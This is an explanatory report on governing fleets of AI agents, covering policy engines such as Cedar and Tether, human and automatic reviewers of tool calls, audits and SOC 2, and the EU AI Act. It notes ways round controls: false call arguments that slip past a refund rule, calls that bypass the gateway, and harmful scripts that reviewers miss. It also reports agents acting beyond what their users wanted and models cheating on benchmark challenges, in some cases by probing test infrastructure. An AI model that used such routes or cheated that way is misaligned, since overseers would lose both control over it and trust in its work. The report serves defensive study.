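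In AgentCore, AWS's service for running agents, a gateway between agents and their tools checks every call that passes through it against Cedar rules. When an agent requests the list of available tools, the gateway leaves out any that the rules would always refuse, so the model doesn't waste calls on them.

A rule can check facts in the caller's signed token, such as a customer's membership tier, and the arguments of the call. The token's facts come from the identity provider and the model can't alter them, but the model supplies the arguments. One of AWS's examples forbids refunds more than 90 days after the order date but takes that date from the arguments, so a model that supplied a wrong date could get past the rule. To prevent this, the refund tool would have to look up the real date itself. A limit on the refund amount doesn't have this weakness, because the tool pays the same amount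 that the engine checked.

Cedar has no loops and stores nothing between requests, which lets software analyze a set of rules mathematically before anyone relies on it. In one of AWS's examples, the analysis finds a refund rule that requires a customer to be both Gold and Platinum and therefore permits no refunds. The analysis can also compare two versions of a policy. In another example, an administrator narrows a discount rule's exception for limited-edition products to orders of more than 200 items. The analysis shows that the new version is more permissive despite the extra condition, because it allows a discount on 73 limited-edition items that the old one refused.

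The analysis can't show whether a consistent rule is the one the company wanted. An example in AWS's documentation describes a refund limit of "$500 or less" but implements it as less than 500, so it refuses a refund of exactly $500. Somebody still has to test rules with ordinary cases, especially at the limits.

### Rules that take earlier events into account

Because Cedar evaluates each request separately, it would permit all three $90 refunds on the same $90 order. AWS has since released Dogwood, an extension of Cedar whose rules can refer to an agent's earlier calls (InfoQ, *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls*, 2026). A Dogwood rule can require an earlier approval or limit a count or running total over a period. The retailer could use a running total to cap the refunds on each order.

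AWS warns against enforcing a cumulative limit by adding up responses, because simultaneous requests can get past it. Suppose a company caps total transfers at $5,000 and an agent sends three requests for $2,000 at the same moment. A rule that adds up the responses from completed transfers would allow all three, because none has finished when the engine checks the others. If the rule adds up requests instead, the engine refuses the third. A request that later fails would presumably still count toward the cap, but wrongly refusing a transfer is usually less harmful than exceeding the cap.

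A company that adds rules about history to a rule set can no longer use Cedar's mathematical analysis on that set. It also needs a trustworthy, lasting record of events that keeps each customer's history separate. AgentCore supports Dogwood, but AWS says Dogwood's open-source interpreter is only for testing.

A history of tool calls also doesn't show where data went. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) addresses this for agents that run shell commands. In its example, an agent uploads a harmless status report to GitHub, copies a confidential inventory over the report, and runs the same upload command again. Tether permits the first upload and refuses the second because it labels each file by sensitivity, and the copy gave the report the inventory's label. The label would also have followed the data through any number of temporary files.

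To find out what a command does, Tether runs it in a disposable copy of the file system and records its system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system. Meanwhile, it holds outgoing network requests. It then infers simple actions such as "read", "copy" and "upload" from the recorded system calls. If the rules permit every action, Tether applies the changes and sends the requests. Otherwise it discards both.

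Tether is conservative. If a script reads one file and then writes another, Tether treats data as having moved between them, even if none did.

The researchers also proved properties of their policy in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. One proof shows that no permitted sequence of actions, however long, can send data marked secret off the local machine. This is much stronger than Cedar's analysis of single requests. But the proof covers only the actions Tether infers, so it gives no protection if Tether misreads what a command did.

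### Duties that follow a permission

Some rules require an agent to do something after a permitted action. Joshi and colleagues built AgenticRei, a prototype for such rules. In one example, an agent may install software on a company machine but must then notify the head of security. In another, a payments agent needs a treasury officer's approval for a high-value payment and must file a report with US authorities within 15 days, unless the customer is in an exempt category. The researchers call the duty an obligation and the exemption a dispensation, and Cedar has no construct for either.

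AgenticRei also lets one rule take priority over another, so an approved export can override a general ban on exporting data. Joshi and colleagues say that simpler engines can't express this policy. That seems overstated for Cedar, where the ban can include the exception in an "unless" clause. The advantage of a separate priority is that a company can control who may change it.

AgenticRei enforces the permission more strictly than the duty. It always records the duty before the agent receives its result, but only the agent can fulfill the duty. The system can only track the deadline and alert someone if the agent misses it, and by then the software is already installed. If the notification is essential, the company should permit the installation only after the log contains the notification.

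### What the tests measured

Sistla and colleagues tested Tether on recorded runs of coding agents from two benchmarks. In some runs the agent did only its assigned task, and in others it also pursued a harmful side task. The researchers rebuilt each environment, replayed the commands and applied one shared set of rules, with file labels and permitted websites chosen from each task's description. Tether stopped all 344 harmful runs. It also blocked 74 of the 1,590 harmless ones, or 4.7%. In 50 of these, the agent tried to edit a protected file without being asked to, so some companies would have wanted the block. In 17, the agent opened secret files, for instance by searching the whole disk.

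The test was favorable to Tether. It included only runs in which Tether could trace every action, which excluded background processes and database operations. Tether can often detect these and block them outright, but a refund agent could hardly work without a database. The test also excluded harm that can be recognized only from what the content means, such as malicious code in a file the agent is allowed to edit. By Sistla and colleagues' count, 28.2% of runs in one benchmark and 22.1% in the other require someone or something to read the content. They also refined their rules by running them on benchmark traces, so false alarms would probably be more common on unfamiliar work.

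They also replayed the same runs through Claude Code's auto mode, in which a second model reviews proposed actions. With its default settings, auto mode stopped fewer harmful runs than Tether and blocked about twice as many harmless ones. When they gave it Tether's rules as text, its false alarm rate fell to 3.5%, but it stopped only 89.2% of the harmful runs. It sometimes gave different verdicts on the same run.

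*Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (Shlomov, Shoham and colleagues, 2026) describes IBM's CUGA, which applies policies at five points. CUGA can block a request before the agent starts, add a procedure to the prompt, add warnings to tool descriptions, hold a risky tool call for a person to review, and reformat the final answer. The researchers tested it with and without the policies on 27 customer-care tasks and 26 back-office tasks. With the policies, the success rate of GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model, rose from 75% to 100% on the customer-care tasks and from 49.2% to 82.3% on the back-office tasks. The two other models tested also improved on both sets.

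These gains came largely from guidance. One policy was a warning about tools known to return errors, and another was an instruction to decline questions the agent had no means of answering. The results show that policies don't have to make an agent less useful, but not how many violations CUGA would stop.

| System | Test | Violations stopped | Legitimate work blocked | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
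| Tether | 1,934 recorded coding runs | 344 of 344 | 74 of 1,590 (4.7%) | No figure per command; tracing slowed the experiments |
| Claude Code auto mode, default settings | The same runs | 315 of 344 (91.6%) | 155 of 1,590 (9.7%) | Not reported |
| CUGA | 53 office tasks, with and without policies | Not measured | Not measured separately; task success rose | No time given; the added instructions use more tokens |
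| AgenticRei | Example policies on one machine | Not measured | Not measured | Under 10 milliseconds per decision |

At 10 milliseconds a decision, a refund copy that makes 200 calls a day would wait a total of two seconds, so delay is no reason to skip the check for rules this simple. Wrongly blocked work could matter more. If refund tasks took ten calls each and Tether's false-alarm rate applied to them, the check would wrongly block 4,700 tasks a day across the fleet.

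### Commands that hide what they do

A rule can check the amount in a call to a refund tool, but a call to a general shell tool has only a string, such as `python report.py`, and the harmful part may be inside the script. In the Tether comparison, auto mode missed attacks hidden in scripts whose behavior the command line didn't reveal.

Tether avoids this problem by observing what the command does. A simpler approach is to limit what any command can do, so that nobody needs to interpret most of them. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes how Codex combines a sandbox that has no network access by default with a policy for when Codex must ask for approval before going further. These controls limit the damage from a script whose purpose is unclear. The script can still write bad code inside the project folder, so someone has to review the code before the company uses it.

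The simplest solution is to omit the shell. The refund agent can do its whole job with its three approved tools, whose arguments a policy engine can check. Developers need general-purpose agents much more often than customer-service departments do.

### Calls that never reach the gateway

AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes enforcing policy on every action that goes through its gateway. If a refund copy has a database password and a network route to the database, it can reach the database without going through the gateway, and the policy engine won't detect it.

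Kaptein and colleagues distinguish between voluntary compliance, in which the agent calls the engine but could skip the call, and enforced compliance, in which every action must pass through the engine before it runs. Kyvvu's agents call the engine before each step, but their compliance is enforced only if the surrounding software makes the call and the agent cannot bypass it.

The retailer can make the gateway unavoidable by giving it the only credentials that the payment system and database accept, and by blocking direct network connections from the copies. An agent that finds another route then has no credentials that work. This is harder with an agent that runs on another company's servers. If the supplier provides only logs, the retailer can check actions afterward but can't stop them, so it should limit such an agent to work where it is acceptable to discover a bad action late.

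### People approve almost everything

The remaining way to check a tool call before it runs is to ask a person. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

Most permission requests are harmless, so a high approval rate isn't necessarily a problem. The share of dangerous requests that people catch matters more. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

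Anthropic was making the case for its own product, and the testers were working in an unfamiliar environment with nothing of their own to lose. An engineer responsible for a live system might well be more careful. The decline over the session is harder to dismiss, because the stakes were equally low at the start.

The study also shows that a tired reviewer adds little as a second check. Auto mode missed 116 of the commands, and the testers caught six of those. Requiring approval from both auto mode and a tester would have raised the share of commands blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%.

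People also find ways to avoid the prompts. As of June, nearly half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern among OpenAI's own staff. A sizable minority had approved every command that starts with "python". One person had permanently approved a command that launches another copy of Codex with no sandbox and no approvals.

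### Automatic reviewers

An automatic reviewer is a second model that approves or blocks tool calls in place of a person. Claude Code's reviewer first makes a quick yes-or-no judgment that leans toward blocking, then reasons at length only about the calls it flagged. It sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't talk it into approving a call. It also doesn't see tool results, where an attacker may have planted instructions.

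In Anthropic's March tests, this reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls and missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data. It also missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. This last set is the most relevant to ordinary use, but it is so small that the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. For example, a user who tells an agent to "clean up the PR" hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

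Later tests were more favorable. After Apollo Research shared some successful attacks and Anthropic strengthened the reviewer, the miss rate on Apollo's synthetic attacks fell from 12% to 7%. In a test by Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempts to plant instructions succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. However, on average only 0.09% succeeded against recent Claude models even with the checks bypassed, so the Trajectory Labs result is weak evidence of how well the reviewer works.

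OpenAI's Auto-review considers only requests to leave the sandbox. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions at the company, 9,280 stayed inside. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals, and stopped and asked the user after the other three. On synthetic tests, the reviewer refused 90.3% of actions that went beyond the user's wishes and 99.3% of those caused by planted instructions in three serious categories. Trębacz and colleagues warn that it isn't a defense against a model that hides its intentions, because such a model could make a harmful request look ordinary or act entirely within the sandbox. The reviewer can also make mistakes, especially in unusual or adversarial situations, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*.

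Fixed rules should therefore handle any limit the retailer can state exactly, such as a refund ceiling. An automatic reviewer is more useful for questions of intent, which are hard to write as rules. An engineer can correct a faulty rule once for all later calls. But when Anthropic tried to fix the consent problem by rewording the reviewer's instructions, it found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

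Automatic review could also make human review manageable. At the rates in OpenAI's snapshot, a fleet that makes a million calls a day would send people 72,000 requests without an automatic reviewer and 300 with one, which a small team could read properly. The retailer should also choose what it asks the team to review. Claude Code users reject only 3% of individual permission requests, but they reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting work.

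## The audit view: collect evidence that the rules were followed

Under the audit view, a control counts only if someone independent of the operator can show that it worked. The retailer's policy engine can log every call it permits or refuses, but the retailer wrote the rules, runs the engine and keeps the log. A bank that asks whether the refund fleet follows its rules therefore still has to trust the retailer. The same problem arises when a sponsor at Microsoft attests to an agent they are responsible for.

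Honest operators need this too, because they are often wrong about their own controls. An administrator may not notice that an MCP lock has no allowlist behind it, or that a hash check skips the prompt. An outsider who tries an unapproved server or changes one word of a prompt can find such mistakes in minutes.

An audit doesn't block or repair anything. It produces evidence about the locks, repairs, access limits and checks that do.

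### How a compliance audit works

An audit starts from criteria, the written requirements that the organization has to meet. One might be that a second person must approve every change to an agent's prompt before it goes live. A control is what the organization does to meet a requirement, such as using a version-control setting that blocks unapproved changes.

Next the auditor needs the population, a complete list of the events the control should have covered. The retailer exports a list of 400 prompt changes from January to June, but it leaves out the regional manager's change from 30 days to 60, because the manager edited live copies directly, outside version control. A careful auditor would make a second list by comparing the prompts of running copies on different dates, then look for changes that appear on only one list. This would still miss any agent that nobody registered.

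The auditor draws a sample from the population, say 25 changes, and looks for an approval dated before each release. A change without one is an exception. For each exception, the auditor asks why it happened and whether another control limited the damage.

The audit ends with an opinion. An unqualified opinion means that the controls met the criteria in all important respects, though the report may still list several exceptions. A qualified opinion identifies a part that fell short, and an adverse opinion means that the failures were widespread. An auditor who couldn't get enough evidence declines to give an opinion. A customer who reads only the opinion can miss an exception that matters a great deal to them.

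### One date or a whole period

Many US software companies give their customers a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm examines the company's controls against criteria from the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA). In a Type 1 report, the auditor judges whether the controls were suitably designed on one date. In a Type 2 report, the auditor also tests whether the controls operated effectively over a period, usually three to twelve months.

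Suppose an engineer turned off the approval setting in March and turned it back on in May. A Type 1 auditor who visited on June 30 would find the setting on and could confirm that it blocks an unapproved change. A Type 2 auditor would include changes from March to May in the sample and would probably find some that nobody approved.

A Type 2 audit still checks only a sample of past activity. With continuous monitoring, software compares every prompt change with its approval as the change happens, so the retailer could learn within minutes that someone had turned the setting off. This is much better for fixing problems, but it doesn't give an outsider a reason to trust the result unless someone independent has tested the monitoring.

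### What a clean sample rules out

Suppose a fraction p of the fleet's calls break policy. A randomly chosen call is fine with probability 1 − p, and n such calls are all fine with probability (1 − p)^n. To say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p, the auditor needs a sample large enough that this probability is at most 5%:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For a rate of 5%, the formula gives 58.4, so the auditor has to check 59 calls and find nothing wrong. For the refund fleet, which makes a million calls a day, it works out like this:

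| Calls checked, with no failures | Failure rate ruled out, at 95% confidence | Off-policy calls a day that remain possible |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | Above about 11% | 113,000 |
| 59 | 5% or more | Just under 50,000 |
| 299 | 1% or more | Just under 10,000 |
| 2,995 | 0.1% or more | Just under 1,000 |
| 29,956 | 0.01% or more | Just under 100 |

Auditors commonly use samples of about 25 for controls that operate many times a day. That is enough to catch a control that fails half the time, but as the first row shows, it gives very weak assurance about a fleet. A single failure also weakens the result. If one of the 59 calls breaks policy, the auditor can rule out only violation rates above about 8%.

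Auditors often test an automated control just once, because unchanged software treats the same input the same way every time. They can learn most of what they need to know about the payment system's ceiling from one refund of $100 and another of $101, provided nobody changed the code during the period. A single test isn't enough for the agent's judgment of whether a photo shows a broken lamp, because the agent may judge the same photo differently on the next run.

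### Failures on rare tasks

The formula assumes that the auditor draws calls or tasks at random from the whole population. An auditor who is used to auditing servers may sample copies of the agent instead.

Suppose the fleet handles 100,000 tickets a day, of which 100 concern recalled products. The approved prompt doesn't mention recalls, and the agent mishandles all 100. The auditor picks 59 copies of the agent and reads one ticket from each. Every copy has the flaw, but the auditor has only a 5.7% chance of drawing a recall ticket and seeing it. Reading ten tickets from each copy raises the chance to about 45%. If the auditor sorts the tickets by type and samples the recalls, the first ticket will show the problem.

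Sampling by copy makes sense for configuration and access, because the copy with the engineer's key has the wrong access whatever ticket it is working on. So the auditor needs a sample of copies for those questions and a sample of tasks for behavior, with extra tasks from the types that could do the most harm. But sorting tasks by type helps only with types that somebody has thought of, and an agent's worst failures may come from requests that don't fit any of them.

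### How long payment-card compliance lasts

Companies that handle payment cards must follow the industry's security standard, PCI DSS, all year, and many have an annual assessment. Verizon, which carries out these assessments, also examines organizations several months before the final one. Nearly all of them had passed an earlier assessment, so the results show how well compliance lasts. Verizon's *2024 Payment Security Report* (2024) gives nine years of them:

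| Year | Organizations with every required control in place | Required controls missing, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 48.4% | 6.8% |
| 2016 | 55.4% | 5.8% |
| 2017 | 52.2% | 7.2% |
| 2018 | 36.7% | 7.2% |
| 2019 | 27.9% | 7.7% |
| 2020 | 43.4% | 4.0% |
| 2021 | 38.9% | 5.9% |
| 2022 | 32.4% | 3.2% |
| 2023 | 14.3% | 4.5% |

In seven of the nine years, more than half of the organizations had let at least one control lapse. The share was higher before 2015. According to the trade magazine Digital Transactions, Verizon's reports for 2013, 2014 and 2015 put the share that failed the interim check at 92.5%, 88.9% and 80%.

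The sharp fall in the 2023 figure deserves much less weight than the general pattern. A single missing control removes an organization from the first column, and the second column was lower in 2023 than in most earlier years. Verizon attributes part of the fall to the work of moving to a new version of the standard. The samples also seem to have been small. The 2023 percentages fit a sample of 63 organizations, so 14.3% was probably nine of them, and the 2022 percentages fit a sample of 34.

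Auditors depend on some of the controls that lapse. In 2023, only 47.6% of the organizations fully met the requirement to test their security regularly. More than a quarter didn't fully meet the requirement to keep an inventory of the systems covered by the rules, and without that inventory an auditor doesn't have a complete list to sample from.

It is harder to tell whether compliance prevents breaches. PYMNTS's *Nearly Half Of Global Firms Fail At Payment Security* reported Verizon's finding that none of the breached organizations it had investigated was fully compliant at the time of the breach. About half of organizations passed their interim checks in that period, so the finding suggests that compliance may help. But investigators look much harder after a breach than assessors do in an ordinary year, and they would probably find a missing control at almost any organization.

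Verizon's figures also don't cover companies without assessments, so they can't show how much the assessments help. A fleet of agents would probably fall out of compliance faster than a card system, because staff can change a prompt in seconds and suppliers keep replacing models.

### Who pays the auditor

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat provides much better evidence on what makes audits work. Industrial plants there had to hire and pay a private auditor to measure their pollution three times a year. The rules already included safeguards against collusion. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could audit a plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certification for inaccurate reports.

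*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that the system was largely corrupt anyway. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit. At most plants, this was less than it cost to take and analyze the readings, so auditors presumably made some of them up. An independent agency repeated the measurements and found that 29% of the audit readings falsely showed a plant meeting the standard. Many of these false readings were just under the limit, where they would attract little attention.

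The researchers worked with the state regulator and included all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. For a random half, they changed four things. They assigned each plant an auditor at random. They paid auditors a flat fee from a central pool, set high enough to cover real measurements. An independent agency made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy, as measured by those visits.

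Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as compliant. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more honestly at the plants with the new ones, so the improvement didn't come from replacing bad auditors with good ones. The plants under the new rules also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest plants cut the most.

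Duflo and colleagues introduced the four changes as a package, so the experiment can't show which one mattered most, and they caution that the results may not carry over to other industries. Pollution is also easy to measure again, but nobody can go back and observe an agent's past actions. A second auditor could still reread a random fifth of the logged tasks that the first auditor passed, or repeat the first auditor's tests.

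The retailer would normally choose and pay its own auditor, as the plants did. A bank that depends on the refund fleet could insist on choosing the auditor instead, or an industry body could assign one and pay from a common fund. Either change would probably improve the audit more than adding criteria would.

### The accusations against Delve

Delve, a US startup, sells software that helps companies prepare for SOC 2 and similar audits. On March 19, 2026, an anonymous former client accused it of fraud. In *Delve*, DeepDelver (2026) alleged that the company produced fake evidence and wrote the conclusions for audit firms that approved reports without proper checks. According to IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), the accusations include Type 2 report conclusions written before the observation period had ended, and controls marked effective with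 no evidence of access reviews or logging.

Delve's *Response to Misleading Claims* denies all this. The company says it only collects information and supplies a draft report, and that independent, licensed auditors test the controls and issue the final one. Customers can bring their own auditor or pick one from Delve's network. Delve attributes similar wording across reports to shared standards, and says its pre-filled documents were templates for customers to edit. In a later statement quoted by Infinity Compliance, Delve blamed a targeted cyberattack and the misrepresentation of internal data, and repeated that it had never signed an audit report.

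The Tech (2026), MIT's student newspaper, reported that the startup program Y Combinator had removed Delve from its directory. In April, Delve was removing substandard audit firms from its network and offering customers free repeat audits, according to Observatorio Global UDLAP's summary of TechCrunch's coverage. Kaushik, a Delve executive, admitted that the company "grew too fast and fell short" of its own standards.

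None of this proves that anyone fabricated evidence. But even on Delve's own account, the company that a client pays to get it through an audit also drafts the report and may supply the auditor, which is uncomfortably close to the arrangement in Gujarat. The pressure extends beyond Delve. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* reports that the AICPA has asked the accountants who inspect other firms' work to look for quality problems as the number of SOC 2 audits grows.

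A customer who receives a SOC 2 report can check without special access that the auditor is licensed, that the report is dated after the end of the period it covers, and that the tests describe the audited company's systems in some detail. If the report lists no exceptions, the customer should find out how large the samples were, though the absence of exceptions isn't necessarily suspicious.

### What a log has to contain

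An auditor has to be able to reconstruct an agent's individual decisions. Suppose a customer complains that the retailer refused her refund 45 days after delivery but gave her neighbor one. The approved prompt allows 30 days. A list of tool calls would show the neighbor's $80 refund but not the reason for it, which is the saved note about loyalty-card members. If the retailer rebuilds its copies every night, that note no longer exists unless the log preserved it.

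Kaptein and colleagues define an agent's path as a series of steps, each with a type, an input and an output, which is a good minimum for a log. Frontier's *Your AI Policy Can't Stop an Agent* (2026), a research firm's review of governance products, argues that a governance system should also know for whom an agent is acting, on what data and under which policy. For the neighbor's refund, that would mean keeping the following:

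| Question | What the log needs |
|---|---|
| Which agent acted, and for whom? | The copy's identity, the credential it used, and the user or agent that assigned the task |
| What was its configuration? | The model version, and hashes of the prompt, tool list and settings that lead to stored copies of each |
| What was in the model's input? | The customer's message, retrieved documents and saved notes, as they were at that moment |
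| What did the agent do? | Every model output and tool call, with arguments, results and times, in order |
| Who or what allowed it? | The policy engine's decision and rule version, plus any human approval and the information that person saw |
| What was the effect? | The payment system's own transaction number |

The auditor can replay the policy engine's decisions from the logged inputs, but running the model again may produce a different answer, so the log has to contain the original output. The model's written reasons are worth keeping too, but they don't prove why it made the call.

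The agent must not be able to edit its own log. The retailer can send entries to a separate system that only accepts additions, and include in each entry a hash of the previous one, so that a later deletion breaks the chain. To find actions that never reached the log, the auditor compares it with a record that someone else keeps. If the bank's records for one day contain 80,000 refunds and the log contains 79,940, then 60 refunds bypassed the log.

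A log this complete is also a liability because it holds customers' messages, addresses and complaints. At a million calls a day, it soon becomes a second customer database. The retailer should restrict who can read it and delete entries after a set period, based on how far back an auditor may need to look.

### Criteria for AI and for agents

An auditor also needs a standard to audit against, such as ISO/IEC 42001. This international standard, published in 2023, sets requirements for how an organization manages AI, including who is responsible and how it assesses risks. Accredited bodies can certify a company against it, and Accounting Today's *Schellman takes the lead as an AI watchdog* describes how one audit firm obtained that accreditation. The certificate covers the company's management of AI but doesn't show how often the refund agent breaks a rule.

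AIUC-1, from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, is a standard for agents. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1*, a consultancy's guide, says that certified organizations have implemented and tested controls on AI risks, and suggests the standard for agents that deal with customers or handle confidential data. Sensiba, an audit firm with provisional accreditation for AIUC-1, describes it as a complement to ISO/IEC 42001, which covers a company's general governance of AI, while AIUC-1 covers the security of the agents themselves. Sensiba names five other firms that audit against AIUC-1, so the choice of auditors is still narrow.

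KPMG was the first of the Big Four accounting firms to obtain the certificate, for an agent that interviews the firm's staff by voice to collect their expertise. Aisha Tahirkheli of KPMG told CFO Dive that certification is evidence of rigor but doesn't eliminate risk. KPMG's certificate covers only that one agent. A company with hundreds of agents can truthfully advertise a certificate that applies only to the least dangerous of them, so a customer should ask which agents, tools and versions the auditor tested.

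According to Schellman, the first firm to audit against the standard, AIUC's business includes certifying, auditing and insuring agents. An insurer that pays for an agent's mistakes loses money if it certifies carelessly, which gives it a reason to be strict that the Gujarat auditors lacked. But AIUC has that reason only if it bears a good part of the losses itself, and it still earns more by certifying more agents.

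In October 2026, AIUC and the AICPA announced a joint certification that they call the first comprehensive independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, 2026). It combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1, according to The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026). The Journal of Accountancy reports that the certification is in a pilot phase and should launch fully in early 2027. The AICPA is also revising the SOC 2 criteria and is taking comments until mid-January. A company that starts preparing now should expect some requirements to change. It is too early to know whether certified agents break fewer rules than others.

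Singapore's government published its voluntary Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. It advises organizations to limit an agent's powers before deployment, make particular people accountable for it, apply technical controls throughout its life and inform its users. An auditor could turn much of this into tests, but first someone has to decide details such as how many approvals one person can meaningfully review in a day.

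### What the EU AI Act asks of deployers

The EU's AI Act puts binding duties on organizations that use high-risk systems. These are mainly systems used for purposes the Act lists, such as hiring, education and credit scoring, or as safety components of regulated products. An agent that ranks the retailer's job applicants would be high-risk, but the refund agent normally would not.

For the hiring agent, the retailer would have to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. It would have to make sure any input data it controls is relevant and representative, monitor how the system works, and report serious incidents. It would also have to tell its workers before using the system on them, and tell applicants that the system plays a part in decisions about them. Public bodies and some private deployers, such as lenders that score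 people's credit, must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before first use.

Deployers must keep the system's automatically generated logs for at least six months if they control them. Many audits need logs from a longer period. If the retailer kept only the minimum, a Type 2 auditor examining a full year would find half of the evidence missing.

These duties were originally due to apply from August 2026, the date given in Kaptein and colleagues' paper and other older ones. An amendment that took effect in July postponed them to December 2, 2027, for the listed purposes and August 2, 2028, for regulated products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

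The retailer should also find out whether the Act treats it as the provider. A company that builds its own hiring agent on a rented model and puts it into service under its own name can also have the provider's duties, which are much heavier.

### Paperwork and delay

Critics complain that audits certify documents instead of practice. Clarence Chio, whose company Coverbase works in this field, argues that the accusations against Delve expose this gap. Critics also complain that audits come too late. As Frontier puts it, a perfectly logged agent "can spend the budget before anybody reads the log".

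Continuous evidence greatly shortens the time it takes to find a flaw. If a flaw causes 100 bad refunds a day and the auditor finds it after a year, the fleet has made 36,500 bad refunds. An hourly check that recognizes the flaw would find it after about four. But an hour is still too long if a flaw leaks the customer database or loses money as fast as Knight Capital did. Evidence is also useless if nobody reads it, as happened with Knight's warning emails. So the retailer needs someone whose job is to act on the evidence, and it still needs hard limits on any action it can't undo.

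Continuous evidence helps less with the paperwork. Reading the refund ceiling from the live payment system every hour provides better evidence than a signed policy or a screenshot. But Delve sells this kind of automation and says its software connects to more than 120 other services. The most serious accusations concern what happened to the evidence before a report came out, and collecting it more often wouldn't have prevented that.

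So an independent auditor should test the monitoring as well as read its results. Suppose the fleet makes 100 off-policy calls a day and the retailer's monitor catches 90. The other ten are among nearly a million calls that the monitor passed, and the auditor would have to read about 260,000 of those for a 95% chance of finding one. Planting violations on test accounts and counting how many the monitor catches takes far less work. By the same formula as before, if the monitor catches all 59 planted violations, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 5% of violations like the ones planted. The auditor has to choose the violations without the retailer's help, since a retailer that knew the test cases could tune its monitor to catch only those.

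## Does the same configuration produce the same behavior?

Device management and configuration management both control a machine's settings and assume that those settings determine what it does. This is a safe assumption for phones, since two phones that require an eight-digit passcode will both reject a six-digit code, today and next month. According to *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026), a proposal for adapting older software contract methods to agents, those methods also assume that compiled code produces identical outputs from identical inputs. If agents' outputs vary widely for identical inputs, the retailer's 5,000 copies of the refund agent could all match the approved record and still treat customers very differently.

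### Policy in the prompt and in the model's training

A company has good reason to manage agents like devices, because a system prompt can hold most of its policy. A retailer writes "refund within 30 days of delivery", and the model applies the rule to cases nobody listed, such as a lamp that arrived in two parcels a week apart. The retailer can change the rule for the whole fleet by editing one sentence.

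AI companies also train their models to rank instructions by source. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, ranks OpenAI's own rules first, then the developer's instructions, then the user's. By default, text in a tool result or a quoted document has no authority. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, is less rigid. Under it, Claude should treat a business that deploys it much like a fairly trusted employer, and follow reasonable instructions even without a stated reason. But users also have some protections that the business can't remove, such as being told when Claude can't help with something so that they can look elsewhere.

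If this training works, neither a customer who claims that the limit is now 60 days nor instructions planted in a support ticket will change the agent's answer. The training also means that the agent won't follow every policy a company writes. For example, it may not obey a prompt that tells it to deceive customers, however securely the retailer locks that prompt.

A company can accidentally weaken this training by fine-tuning a model, which means training it further on the company's own examples. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) reviewed 20 ways of controlling models in use and concluded that fine-tuning removes controls inside the model, while controls on the surrounding platform can remain. The retailer should therefore treat a fine-tuned model as a new model, even if its prompt stays the same.

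### How well models follow written rules

Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts*, tested seven models as financial advisers. Each conversation had six turns, and another model scored every turn against 12 rules. In half of the conversations, software added the rules to the prompt and monitored compliance. Agents in that half followed the strict rules, such as giving risk disclaimers and not leaking personal information, in 97.3% of checks, with model averages from 88.2% for Mistral Large 3 to 100% for three others. Agents in the other conversations followed them in 96.1% of checks, so training probably accounts for most of the compliance.

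Claude Opus 4.6 complied in 94.6% of checks, but a conversation contained about 36 checks of strict rules, so it averaged 1.9 violations per conversation. Newer models may well do better.

The experiment mostly used rules that models tend to follow anyway. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) studied a rule that models have a reason to break. Twenty-two models attempted 23 cybersecurity challenges under three prompts. With no instruction about cheating, they cheated in 33.0% of runs, for example by searching the internet for a published solution. The strictest prompt, which listed forbidden behaviors and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, reduced cheating to 8.5% of runs.

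This is a large improvement for a few sentences of text, and under the strictest prompt 14 of the models got no passes by cheating. But the other eight still did, and cheating increased in four models. Some of those increases could be due to chance, because each model attempted each task only once per prompt, so two extra cheats would raise its rate by almost nine percentage points. The remaining cheating also shifted from web searches toward probing the test's own infrastructure. Kaptein and colleagues similarly warn that restrictions can push an agent onto paths nobody anticipated.

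The same sentence in a prompt can therefore have very different effects depending on the model and how much the rule interferes with the task.

### The same task, run again

A language model writes text in small pieces called tokens. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. Two copies with identical prompts can therefore produce different words. In an agent, each output becomes part of the next input, so a small difference can lead to a different sequence of steps.

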